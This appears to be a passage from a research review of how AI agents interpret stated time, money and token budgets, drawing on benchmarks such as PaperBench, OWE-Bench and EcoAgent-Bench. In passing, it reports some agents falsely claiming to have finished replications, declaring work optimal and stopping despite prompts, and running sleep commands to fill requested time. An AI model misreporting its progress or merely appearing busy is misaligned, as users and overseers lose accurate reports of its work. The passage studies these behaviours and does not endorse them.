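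But agents that can see a running count do not always finish early. In *CodeClash* (2025), models revise programs that then compete against one another. The harness, again mini-SWE-agent, showed the agent its step number, its spending so far and both limits after every command. The limits were 30 turns and one dollar per round. Agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models frequently used all 30 turns. Those models were not necessarily treating the number as a target, because a competing program, unlike a bug fix, can always be improved.

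## Do agents that are given many hours of work time use them?

Researchers often give agents hours or days to work on things that, unlike a bug fix, can nearly always be improved, such as an aircraft design or a predictive model. An agent that stops with hours left is not treating its time allowance as a target, but one that works until the end may be treating it as either a target or a ceiling.

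### Early agents that stopped within minutes

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. In two general-purpose harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, although its instructions were to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours.

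Some runs were short because the agent's commands overloaded the machine's memory or disk and killed the process, not because the agent decided to stop.

A third harness, AIDE, keeps prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours are up or the agent has produced 500 candidate solutions, so the model doesn't decide when to stop. With AIDE, GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7 percent of competitions, compared with 4.4 percent in OpenHands and 0.8 percent in MLAB. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions, so the extra working time may explain only part of the gap. Raising AIDE's limit to 100 hours increased GPT-4o's medal rate to 11.8 percent.

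### Taking away the option to stop

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. The instructions stated the 12-hour limit, added that a good solution should need all of it, and told agents to keep going unless they had reproduced every core contribution.

All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early anyway, claiming either that they had completed the replication or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Few of the claims of completion can have been true, since the best of these models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 13.2 percent.

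Starace and colleagues then built a second version, IterativeAgent, which removed the model's ability to end the run. This resembles budget forcing, which prevents a model from ending its reasoning. They also changed the prompts to tell the model that it had plenty of time and should take only the next step.

| Model | Time limit | Score when it could stop | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
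| o3-mini | 12 hours | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 12 hours | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o1 | 36 hours | not tested | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 hours | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The gains for o1 and o3-mini suggest that stopping early had lowered their scores, but the new prompts may have helped too. The prompts probably hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had rarely stopped early and scored lower in the new version.

Even when o1 couldn't stop early, it made poor use of the later hours. Tripling its time limit added only 1.6 points, and its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. When it lost the option to stop, its score for writing the required code rose from 19.5 to 43.3 percent, but its score for getting that code to run fell from 5.7 to 4.5 percent.

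### How much of their time current models use

Newer models usually work much longer than older ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft and speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. None of the tasks has a pass mark, so the agent has to decide when its work is good enough. A score of 0 percent means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 percent is an estimate of the best attainable result.

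| Model | Share of time limit used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92% | 32.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 11.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 63% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 61% | 13.6% |
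| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 12.4% |
| Beam 1.0 | 32% | 3.3% |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1% |

About 91 percent of runs ended with the agent's own final submission, so these shares of time used mostly reflect the agents' choices. Those choices can change quickly between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 used 65 percent of its time, while Fable 5.2, released about two months later, used 86 percent.

Time used is only a rough measure of effort. Fable 5.2 used less of its allotted time than GPT-6 Astra but more than twice as many tokens, 211 million per task compared with 89 million. At the longer limits, the two Claude models that Cole and colleagues studied more closely spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

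Cole and colleagues also ran six models with time limits as short as 1/128 of the full time, or just under four minutes for an eight-hour task. Astra and Sol used essentially all of every limit, Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88 percent, and Opus 5.5 used 60 to 75 percent. The budget response of both Claude models over this range is therefore within about 0.05 of 1.

That doesn't establish that the agents treated the stated hours as a target, because they could have spent far more time on these tasks than any of the limits allowed. Astra and Sol may even have ignored the stated hours, since the software enforced every limit.

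Other recent agents have left much of their allowance unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research runs in which the agents could check their remaining time, tokens and outside computing at any moment. Both runs used less than half of the API budget, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The paper also cites a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models. According to the note, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

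### Changing only the stated hours

In the most informative experiment, Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the same task with different time limits. The enforced limit changed along with the stated one, but no Opus run reached it, so enforcement can't explain the differences. They also ran part of the test with GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai.

| Task | Model | Stated hours | Average hours worked | Utilization | Budget response |
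|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Opus 5.5 | 4 | 1.2 | 29% | |
| Aircraft design | Opus 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 32% | 1.1 |
| Aircraft design | Opus 5.5 | 16 | 8.9 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Storm-surge forecast | Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2.3 | 58% | |
| Storm-surge forecast | Opus 5.5 | 8 | 3.4 | 43% | 0.6 |
| Aircraft design | GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1.57 | 20% | |
| Aircraft design | GLM-5.3 | 16 | 1.61 | 10% | 0.04 |

The aircraft results for Opus fit the scale reading better than the ceiling or target reading, because Opus did a larger job when it had more time but didn't try to fill that time. It worked for about two and a half hours with an eight-hour limit, and for little more than one hour with a four-hour limit. If Opus had treated the limit only as a ceiling, it would probably have done the longer job in both cases, since that job would have fit within four hours. If it had treated the limit as a target,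 it would have used nearly all the time in both cases.

The extra work raised scores. Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design with eight hours than with four, and another 10.8 points higher with sixteen. On the storm-surge task, doubling the time limit added 7.1 points.

The agent could test its aircraft on only twelve practice flights, and Opus used all twelve in every run with a four-hour or eight-hour limit. The median run reached its twelfth flight after 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. That is a budget response of 0.63, smaller than the response in average hours, which a minority of long runs raised. With sixteen hours, Opus spaced its flights about four times as far apart as with eight.

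Opus may instead have been treating the limit as a ceiling but underestimating its own speed. An agent that expects each step to take longer than it does will rush a four-hour job and finish early. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three other agents to predict how long tasks would take them, and between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were too high. But Fable 5.1, the only Claude model of the three, overestimated by a factor of 1.3 on average, too little to explain why Opus left more than two thirds of its time unused. Opus also had accurate information about the time remaining when it stopped.

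GLM-5.3 worked almost exactly as long with sixteen hours as with eight. It may treat the limit as a ceiling and estimate that the work takes about an hour and a half, or it may ignore the limit.

### Agents told to fill the time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents can work for a set period when asked. Their prompt told the agent to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, so the test can't show how an agent interprets a time allowance given without that instruction. Each of 222 tasks had three versions, and the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest. The only limit on a run was a hidden cutoff at twice the longest requested time for that task.

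When the requested time rose by a factor of 16, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Fable 5.1 1.9 times. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, so it can pace itself without an enforced limit. Fable 5.1 stopped early on 89 percent of the longest requests, typically after about 30 percent of the requested time. The gap between Astra and Fable persisted when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the two models' harnesses.

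Fable 5.1 responded to its budget much more on open-ended work. Its budget response was 0.77 on five benchmarks where there is always more to build or improve, and 0.16 on the other thirteen. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. An agent tested only on questions with a single answer could therefore seem much less responsive to its budget than it is.

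An agent can use most of its requested time because it follows the instruction literally, even after running out of things to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs that finished on time, excluding simple question answering. Near the end of 11 runs, the agent was still changing the result or running a necessary job. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command to wait until the time was up.

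### Why agents stop early

An agent may stop because it believes it has finished, because it is stuck, or because it judges it has done enough. The transcripts contain examples of all three, but often they show only the agent's stated reason.

Many of the PaperBench agents claimed to have finished. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes similar behavior in agents trying to speed up code for graphics processors. They repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help much, because a restarted agent resumes the conversation in which it decided to stop and tends to make the same decision again.

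Other PaperBench agents ended their runs, saying they were stuck. One of the two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* got stuck without ending its run. It ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although 110 hours remained.

There is less evidence that agents stop because they judge their work to be good enough. On a task that involved compressing a database's change history, Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain, though it had not tested its solution on larger, unfamiliar data. The research agent that finished seven hours early is harder to classify, because its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper again and it had little reason to think the work was good. The study attributes the unused budgets to agents' poor sense of how much they can do in an hour.

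Cole and colleagues reviewed 720 Opus transcripts and found that Opus also often stopped because too little time remained. On four of five tasks, it checked its deadline in the first or second step and stopped when it no longer had time for another change and a full check. It used between 71 and 92 percent of its time on these tasks and left the rest mostly as a safety margin.

On the fifth task, aircraft design, Opus often stopped with hours left. Its stated reason was that it couldn't check further changes without more test flights. This was accurate but incomplete, because Opus used up its flights faster when it had fewer hours.

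## Do agents spend more money when they are given a larger sum?

In the clearest test so far, three agents all spent more when they had a larger budget, though their spending grew by a much smaller factor than the budget. The tasks were ones that a cheap search could answer, and the money was imaginary, as it was in the other experiments in this section. A test of spending has to record what the agent bought as well as how much it spent, because an agent can only use up money by buying something, whereas it can use up hours by waiting, as some GPT-6 Astra runs did.

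### A price list for tools

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, put a price on every action an agent could take and gave the agent a budget in the same units. They work at the software company Atlassian, and their benchmark contains 304 tasks. The main prices were:

| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Look for available tools | 8 |
| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
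| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Hire a deep research agent | 260 |
| Page a human | 520 |

Wu, Gong and colleagues set prices in units that don't correspond to dollars but keep the rough proportions of real prices, so deep research costs about 14 times as much as a local search. To check how much the exact prices mattered, they multiplied or divided every price by a random factor of up to two. None of these random changes altered whether the intended way of solving a task cost more or less than the contrasting poor choice.

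A cheap search is enough for 72 of the tasks. One of them asks who introduced a 14th-century system of notation, and a local document names John Kukuzelis. A scripted agent that used only cheap tools spent 82 units on this question. Another 115 tasks require a fact from a source that only deep research can reach. One asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. A script that bought deep research found the answer, Marvel, for 322 units.

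The benchmark comes with a formula for how an economical agent would choose. Let C be the total cost of a run, B the budget, R the value of a correct answer and λ the weight placed on cost. The run's score is:

- R − λC if the answer is correct and C is no more than B
- −λC if the answer is wrong and C is no more than B
- minus infinity if C is more than B

The budget is only a limit in this formula. Once the agent can afford the best option, a larger budget doesn't change which option is best, so an agent that maximizes this score is a ceiling reader. The agents tested did nearly the opposite of what such an agent would do. On the cheap tasks, a score-maximizing agent would spend the same amount at every budget that covers a cheap search. On the costly tasks, it would buy no deep research until the budget reached about 322 units, and would then buy it every time.

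### More spending where little was needed

Wu, Gong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked through the 72 cheap tasks once at each of three budgets. The table gives average spending, with utilization in brackets, and the budget response between neighboring budgets:

| | Budget 90 | Budget 240 | Budget 480 | Response, 90 to 240 | Response, 240 to 480 |
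|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 (38%) | 62 (26%) | 90 (19%) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Sonnet | 122 (136%) | 161 (67%) | 191 (40%) | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 (129%) | 191 (80%) | 248 (52%) | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Across the full range of budgets, the budget response is 0.58 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for Sonnet and 0.45 for Gemini. All three models left a larger share unspent as the budget grew, so none of them treated the budget as a target.

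Each model ran each task only once at each budget, so some of the differences could be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. If the budget had no effect, each model's three averages could fall in any of six orders, and the probability that all three models' averages would rise steadily with the budget is 1 in 216.

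The way the budget was enforced could also have produced part of the increase. Runs could go over budget, since Sonnet and Gemini averaged well above 90 units when that was their limit. In the main experiment, they overspent on 74 and 99 percent of the cheap tasks respectively, and every such run counted as a failure. Wu, Gong and colleagues don't say whether the software let these runs continue. If it ended a run after the purchase that broke the limit, an agent that had spent 80 units and then bought a web search would still finish at 150. Higher budgets could then have raised the averages because fewer runs were cut off, as in the tests of search agents.

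This explanation fits GPT-5.4 least well. It spent an average of 62 units at a budget of 240, so probably few of its runs came near the limit. Its average still rose by almost half when the budget doubled, so its spending probably did depend on the stated amount.

The models spent their extra units on different things. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research on these tasks, and its spending rose by 56 units from the smallest budget to the largest, less than the price of one web search. Sonnet bought deep research once, at the largest budget. That purchase added fewer than 4 units to its average, so nearly all of its increase came from cheaper actions.

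Deep research costs 260 units, so of the three budgets (90, 240 and 480), only 480 could cover it. Gemini bought it on 1.4 percent of tasks at budgets of 90 and 240, but on 19.4 percent at 480. If it bought the tool once in each of those runs, the added purchases account for about 47 of the 57 units by which its average spending rose from 240 to 480. Gemini seems to have been more willing to buy an expensive tool once it could afford it, even though a cheap search would have found the answer.

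An agent that treats its budget only as a ceiling could still show an increase like Gemini's. Suppose it misjudges what the tasks need and wants the best tool for every one. If that tool can't be bought in part, the agent's spending will jump as soon as the budget covers it. The agent can then look as if it read the larger budget as a request for more thorough work.

The smaller increases have a similar explanation. The tasks need few units in principle, but an agent that searches badly may still lack an answer after several purchases, and a larger budget lets it try again. Wu, Gong and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 got only 25 percent of the cheap tasks right in the main experiment, even when they scored its answers without regard to spending. They attribute this to guessing from memory. Its average of 34 units at the smallest budget fits this, because a local search and one document together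 cost 40. To tell whether agents take a larger budget as a sign that they should spend more or just use it for more attempts, one would have to compare spending only on questions where the agent had already found the answer.

### The purchase that GPT-5.4 rarely made

GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the budget on the 115 tasks that required deep research. Wu, Gong and colleagues gave it 202, 370 or 644 units. The solution costs about 322 units, so the smallest budget was too small and the largest was about twice what it needed. GPT-5.4 bought deep research on none of the tasks at the smallest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the largest.

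The model used no tools in 64 to 79 percent of these runs, depending on the budget. An agent that never searches doesn't find out that the cheap evidence is inadequate, so it has little reason to pay for better evidence. That may explain more of the result than thrift does.

GPT-5.4 did search in the song example, where its budget was 480 units. It spent 228 on local and web searches and then declined to answer. The searches left it with 252 units, 8 too few for deep research, which would have been the right purchase. With these prices, an agent has to decide fairly early whether to buy the expensive tool, and a steady rise in spending with the budget doesn't show that it makes this decision well.

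An agent with low average spending can also be wasteful. Across all 304 tasks in the main experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 97 units, compared with 207 for Sonnet and 268 for Gemini. But it succeeded within budget on only 3.9 percent of the tasks, so it spent about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet and 1,540 for Gemini.

Some other agents did much better at the tasks, but their results don't show how they would spend. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, solved 96 percent of the tasks in the group that rewards saving. It worked with files and saw a different price list. Wu, Gong and colleagues calculated its cost afterwards from its running time and the number of files it had changed, and they caution that this figure doesn't measure what the agent chose to buy. They also varied the budget only for the three models in the table above.

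### Changing the price instead of the sum

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the total budget at $10,000 and varied the price of a web search. The agent had to describe 500 people, products and other entities taken from real chat logs. One was "CDA01", a device for measuring electric current. The agent saw one question at a time and decided whether to search before answering.

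The budget covers all 500 questions at $20 a search, 200 at $50 and 100 at $100. The prompt gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions and the number of searches so far. One of its two versions also gave the number of searches the agent could still afford, which the agent otherwise had to work out itself. Wu, Lee and colleagues let the models continue after the money had run out so that they could count how many searches the models would make.

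Most of the six open models made fewer searches as the price rose, but they usually made more than they could afford. For comparison, the third column takes the number of searches each model made when the prompt didn't mention cost and multiplies it by $50 to show what that many searches would cost with a $10,000 budget.

| Model | Searches when cost was not mentioned | Cost at $50 each | Behavior when told the remaining searches |
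|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 280 | $14,000 | Kept closest to the budget |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 150 | $7,500 | Second closest |
| Gemma3-27B | about 460 | $23,000 | Often over budget, even above $50 a search |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | about 475 | $23,750 | Often over budget, even above $50 a search |
| Llama3.2-3B | 500 | $25,000 | Responded weakly to price |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0 | $0 | Responded weakly to price |

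When each search cost $50, GPT-OSS-120B could have stayed within the budget without changing its behavior, so its good compliance is partly due to how it usually behaves. Qwen3-30B-A3B provides better evidence of a response to the budget, because its usual number of searches would have exceeded the budget by $4,000.

Mistral never searched when the prompt didn't mention cost, yet Wu, Lee and colleagues describe it as searching more than Gemma or GPT-OSS when the prompt stated a price. Text about a budget may draw a model's attention to a tool even when the text is meant to limit the tool's use. As with the irrelevant sentence that helped agents repair programs, a researcher would need to try a neutral sentence about searching to test this.

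Every model failed to control its searches when it had to work out how many it had left, even though this only required subtracting the money spent from $10,000 and dividing by the price of a search. The models seem to have responded more to a count of searches than to a sum of money. Coding agents also benefited from a count of the commands they had left, while a token counter made little difference.

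In this design, a higher price reduces the number of searches an agent can afford, but it also makes each search a worse bargain. An agent with unlimited money might reasonably decline to pay $50 for a search it would have made for $1, so fewer searches at a higher price don't establish that the agent was tracking its budget. Holding the price at $50 and changing the total from $2,500 to $25,000 would separate the two effects.

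The study also compared the agents' purchases with the most useful ones. The agents mostly chose poorly, and their choices got worse as they could afford more searches. Part of the gap between their purchases and the best ones was unavoidable, because the agents saw the questions one at a time and couldn't save money for one they hadn't seen. But more searching often helped little. Wu, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without a budget, and it scored 0.85 with no searches and 0.86 when it searched for every entity. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only where it helped, on 39 percent of the questions.

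### What shopping agents make of "around 300 yuan"

A shopping budget differs from a budget for tools because the money pays for the result itself. Someone who asks for a phone and accessories for about 3,000 yuan may be signaling the quality they want, so an agent that spends only 1,000 yuan could disappoint them even if every item works.

Li, Mao and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com tested how agents interpret different ways of stating such a budget in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026). They built a simulated store from a fixed copy of a catalog with more than 4 million products, plus takeout and local shops. In each of 291 tasks, the agent had to choose several items that work together, such as a device with matching accessories or a meal for a group, and pick the best combination from five or six coupons.

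To set the budget for a task, Li, Mao and colleagues first had another agent find a suitable basket, which the tested agents never saw. They calculated the lowest price a customer could pay for that basket, including coupons and delivery fees. They then subtracted and added 15 percent of that price, or 5 yuan if that was larger, to get a budget range, and rounded its ends outward. For a basket costing 298.14 yuan, the margin is 44.72 yuan and the range is 250 to 350 yuan.

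Each task stated its budget in one of three ways, which Li, Mao and colleagues assigned at random. With the same example basket, the versions would be:

| Wording | Payments that count as correct | Number of tasks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final payable should not exceed 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 100 | 85% |
| The final payable should be between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 103 | 87% |
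| The budget is around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 88 | 49% |

The shares are averages over 11 models, each run with thinking on and off. Every model did worse with "around" than with the other two wordings. In the "around" tasks, 36 percent of the baskets cost less than the lower end of the interval. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that agents often read "around" as an upper limit.

Agents succeeded 87 percent of the time with explicit ranges, which shows that they can find a basket that costs enough. The low payments with "around" therefore can't be mainly due to a lack of suitable products or an inability to reach a minimum.

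The width of the accepted interval doesn't explain the difference either. The same formula produced the interval for both wordings, and random assignment should have spread cheap and expensive baskets fairly evenly between them. But the agents in the "around" tasks did not know where the interval ended. Li, Mao and colleagues chose the 15 percent margin after asking 35 people which payments they would still call "about" a stated amount. The median limits were 17 percent below the amount and 13 percent above it, so roughly half of them would have accepted a payment more than 17 percent below. Some of the baskets that failed might have satisfied many customers.

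The cap and the range also refer to the "final payable", while the third wording refers only to "the budget". An agent given the third wording could reasonably aim for 300 yuan of goods and then apply the coupons, which would lower the payment. In Li, Mao and colleagues' example of a coupon calculation, the goods cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes off 20 yuan, another takes 10 percent off the remaining 130, and delivery adds 5, for a final payment of 122 yuan. If a customer had asked for a basket of "around 150 yuan" and the hidden basket had cost exactly that, the accepted interval would have been 125 to 175. An agent that chose goods worth 150 yuan before discounts would have failed for spending too little.

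Each request also included an instruction to find the coupon combination that saves the most money. This applies only to the choice of coupons, not goods, and the benchmark judges the coupons against the agent's own basket. But an agent might take the instruction as a sign that the customer wants to pay as little as possible. Agents given explicit ranges had the same instruction and still reached the lower limit. It may have more influence when the budget is vague, because "around 300 yuan" doesn't set a minimum that would override it.

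The high payments don't quite fit the idea that agents read "around 300" as an upper limit of 300. If they did, they should go over 350 less often than agents told not to exceed 350. Yet failures other than low payments came to 15 percent with "around", the same as the failure rate for the cap. This comparison is rough because both figures may include baskets without a valid total. The number of baskets in the cap tasks that cost less than the lower end of the hidden interval would be more informative, because low payments should be about as common with both wordings if agents read them the same way.

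Agents probably tend to spend less when a budget is approximate, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this is because they read the number as a limit. A version without coupons, in which all three wordings referred to the final payment, would make this clearer.

The experiment also doesn't show whether agents spend more when they are given a larger sum. Each request came with only one budget, based on the cost of a basket that would satisfy it. Requests for expensive goods therefore had larger budgets, and agents would spend more on them even if they ignored the budget. To measure the budget's effect, researchers would have to give agents the same shopping request with different budgets, such as 300, 600 and 1,200 yuan.

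### Paying more for the same item

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) varied the budget of a buyer agent negotiating with a seller agent over the price of a product. Buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it fell below their budget. Buyers with budgets below the retail price bargained harder and got larger reductions.

The budget limit itself explains part of this pattern. If a product sells for $100, a buyer with $85 can buy it only at a discount of at least 15 percent, while a buyer with $150 can pay full price. The first buyer's completed purchases would therefore show larger discounts even if both buyers were equally keen to save money. The tendency to accept early with a generous budget is stronger evidence that the budget affects how agents bargain, because a buyer who can afford the retail price can still ask for less.

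If the buyer with $85 paid $85 and the buyer with $150 paid the full $100, the budget response would be 0.29. The second buyer would have used the budget to judge whether a price was acceptable, and stopped looking for a better one. The scale reading would not explain this response, since both buyers would get the same item. The second buyer would also not be treating the budget as a target, since a third of it would be unspent.

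*The Automated but Risky Game* warns that people who give an agent a generous limit, or let it see their account balance, could regularly overpay for this reason. Some buyers made the opposite mistake and kept asking for reductions after the seller had named the lowest price it would accept, and the negotiation ended in deadlock.

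## What do these responses show about how models judge how much is wanted?

An agent may respond weakly to a stated budget because it can't tell how much it has used or will need. It may also track its spending well enough but take the number to mean something the experimenter didn't intend. Only the second case is evidence about how models judge how much is wanted, so it helps to know first how well agents can measure their own spending.

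### How well agents forecast their own spending

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate how much more of a resource they need. They recorded an agent's whole attempt at a task, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, asking after each turn how much more the task would take. The model saw the history, the limit and the amount used so far. It could answer with a range or declare that the task could no longer succeed within the limit. Because the questions came after the attempt, the resources used for forecasting did not count towards the total being forecast.

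Five models took part in four kinds of task. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The others were answering questions by searching, fixing bugs from SWE-bench, and running a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space. The table gives the share of forecasts whose range contained the true remaining amount, counting only cases in which the task did succeed within the limit:

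| Model | Puzzle | Search | Coding | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

A model could have raised its score by giving very wide ranges, so the figures partly reflect overconfidence. But in all 20 combinations of model and task, the models also underestimated the remaining amount more often than they overestimated it. Models that succeeded at more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting (correlation about 0.35).

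The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents keep spending on tasks that are unlikely to succeed.

Some of that spending occurs because no one asks the agent to reconsider while it is working. When asked in the replay, GPT-5.2 Instant declared 124 of its 215 failing runs impossible at some point, yet the original runs had continued. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run at the first such declaration would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, but reduced the share of successful runs by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Poor judgement explains more of the waste for Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged only 62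 of 169 failing runs.

Models also struggle to forecast their token use before they begin work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models forecast their own use on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each agent could inspect the code and run commands, but was told to produce an estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models underestimated their use, especially the number of tokens they would read, which make up most of an agent's total.

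Some of this error comes from variation between runs. When a model worked on the same task four times, its most expensive run used on average about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, so even an ideal forecaster would often miss. Forecasting cost Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a third as much as the task itself, and it cost two older Claude models more than twice as much as the task. An agent with a tight budget might reasonably skip the forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that an inexpensive probe can predict what a new coding task will cost, so there may be cheaper ways to get this information.

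Training improves forecasts somewhat. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast on the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at telling feasible runs from infeasible ones rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent, but even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the true amount only 47 percent of the time. With the same method, the ranges contained the true amount 78.5 percent of the time on the warehouse task. However, models that trained on one task and then forecast on another kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score, so they had probably learned more about how much particular tasks require than about how to predict their own spending in general.

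### What poor forecasting can explain

Neither study varied a stated budget, so neither measured how agents respond to one. Their results do suggest that agents may exceed small budgets partly because they underestimate how many tokens a task will take. If an agent has a budget of 1,500 tokens and expects to need 1,000 for a task that will take 3,000, it has no reason to economize until most of the budget is gone, even if it treats the budget as a strict limit. Such underestimates may partly explain why agents with an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens used about six times that many.

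Poor forecasting is a much weaker explanation for leaving a large budget unspent. An agent that is trying to use its whole budget doesn't need a forecast, because it can keep working until a counter shows that little is left. The search agents that had a running count of their tool calls still left most of the larger budgets unused.

Whether agents overestimate or underestimate what they use also seems to depend on the unit. The agents in these two studies underestimated their token use, while the agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiment usually overestimated how long their work would take. If the same agent makes both errors, it will think a token budget allows more work than it does and a time budget allows less. It could then respond differently to the two budgets even if it interprets both in the same way.

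Shopping agents avoid most of these problems because they can add up the prices exactly before they commit to anything. They still did much better with an explicit range than with "around". The sums are no harder with "around", so the agents must have been responding to the wording. Training also changed how Aggarwal and Welleck's model used a number, from an exact length to a maximum, and a change in its ability to count would not explain that.

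### When a budget is evidence of what someone wants

If interpretation matters, one can ask which interpretation is correct. On the scale reading, a budget's size is evidence of how much the person wants, and one can use probability theory to work out how strong that evidence is.

Take an invented request that could be for a quick job or a thorough one. Before the agent sees any budget, the probability that the person wants a thorough job is 0.3. People who want a thorough job grant a large budget with probability 0.6, and people who want a quick one do so with probability 0.1. When a large budget arrives, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

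P(thorough | large budget) = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

A small budget lowers the probability to (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 0.16.

Now suppose the platform gives every user the large budget. The probability of having it is then 1 both for people who want a thorough job and for people who want a quick one, so the formula returns the original 0.3. The agent learns nothing from the budget about what this person wants, though it should still stay within the budget if it is a limit.

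An agent often can't tell where a number came from. If there was an even chance beforehand that the platform set the budget, the large budget has probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 when the person wants a thorough job and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 when the person wants a quick one. The four cases compare as follows:

| What the agent sees | Probability that the person wants a thorough job |
|---|---|
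| A large budget that the person chose | 0.72 |
| A small budget that the person chose | 0.16 |
| A large budget that every user gets | 0.30 |
| A large budget that may be either | 0.38 |

In the last case, a large budget raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.38. It could therefore be sensible to respond weakly to a budget whose origin is unknown. The 200,000-token figure that Claude Haiku 4.5 receives with every request is a real default of this kind.

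Many experimental budgets carry little information about what anyone wants. Aggarwal and Welleck drew theirs at random, and Nabi and colleagues set theirs at twice the estimated cost of one attempt. The shopping budgets are an exception, because Li, Mao and colleagues calculated them from the price of a suitable basket, so a larger budget went with a larger purchase.

In a controlled test, an experimenter who assigns budgets of 10, 40 and 160 to the same task wants the same thing from all three runs. An agent that works harder at 160 is therefore wrong about what the experimenter wants, although it may be right about most people who set a budget of 160. The test measures what the agent infers from the budget, but not whether that inference is accurate. Checking accuracy would require budgets set by real users and a record of what those users hoped to receive.

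Even a budget that a person chose with care may reflect something other than how much work they want, such as how hard the task looks. A person who grants a large budget because a bug looks difficult is not asking for an unusually thorough fix. People are also poor judges of how hard a task will be for an agent. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long each coding task would take a professional developer. The two were only modestly related, and about 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

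### The case for each reading

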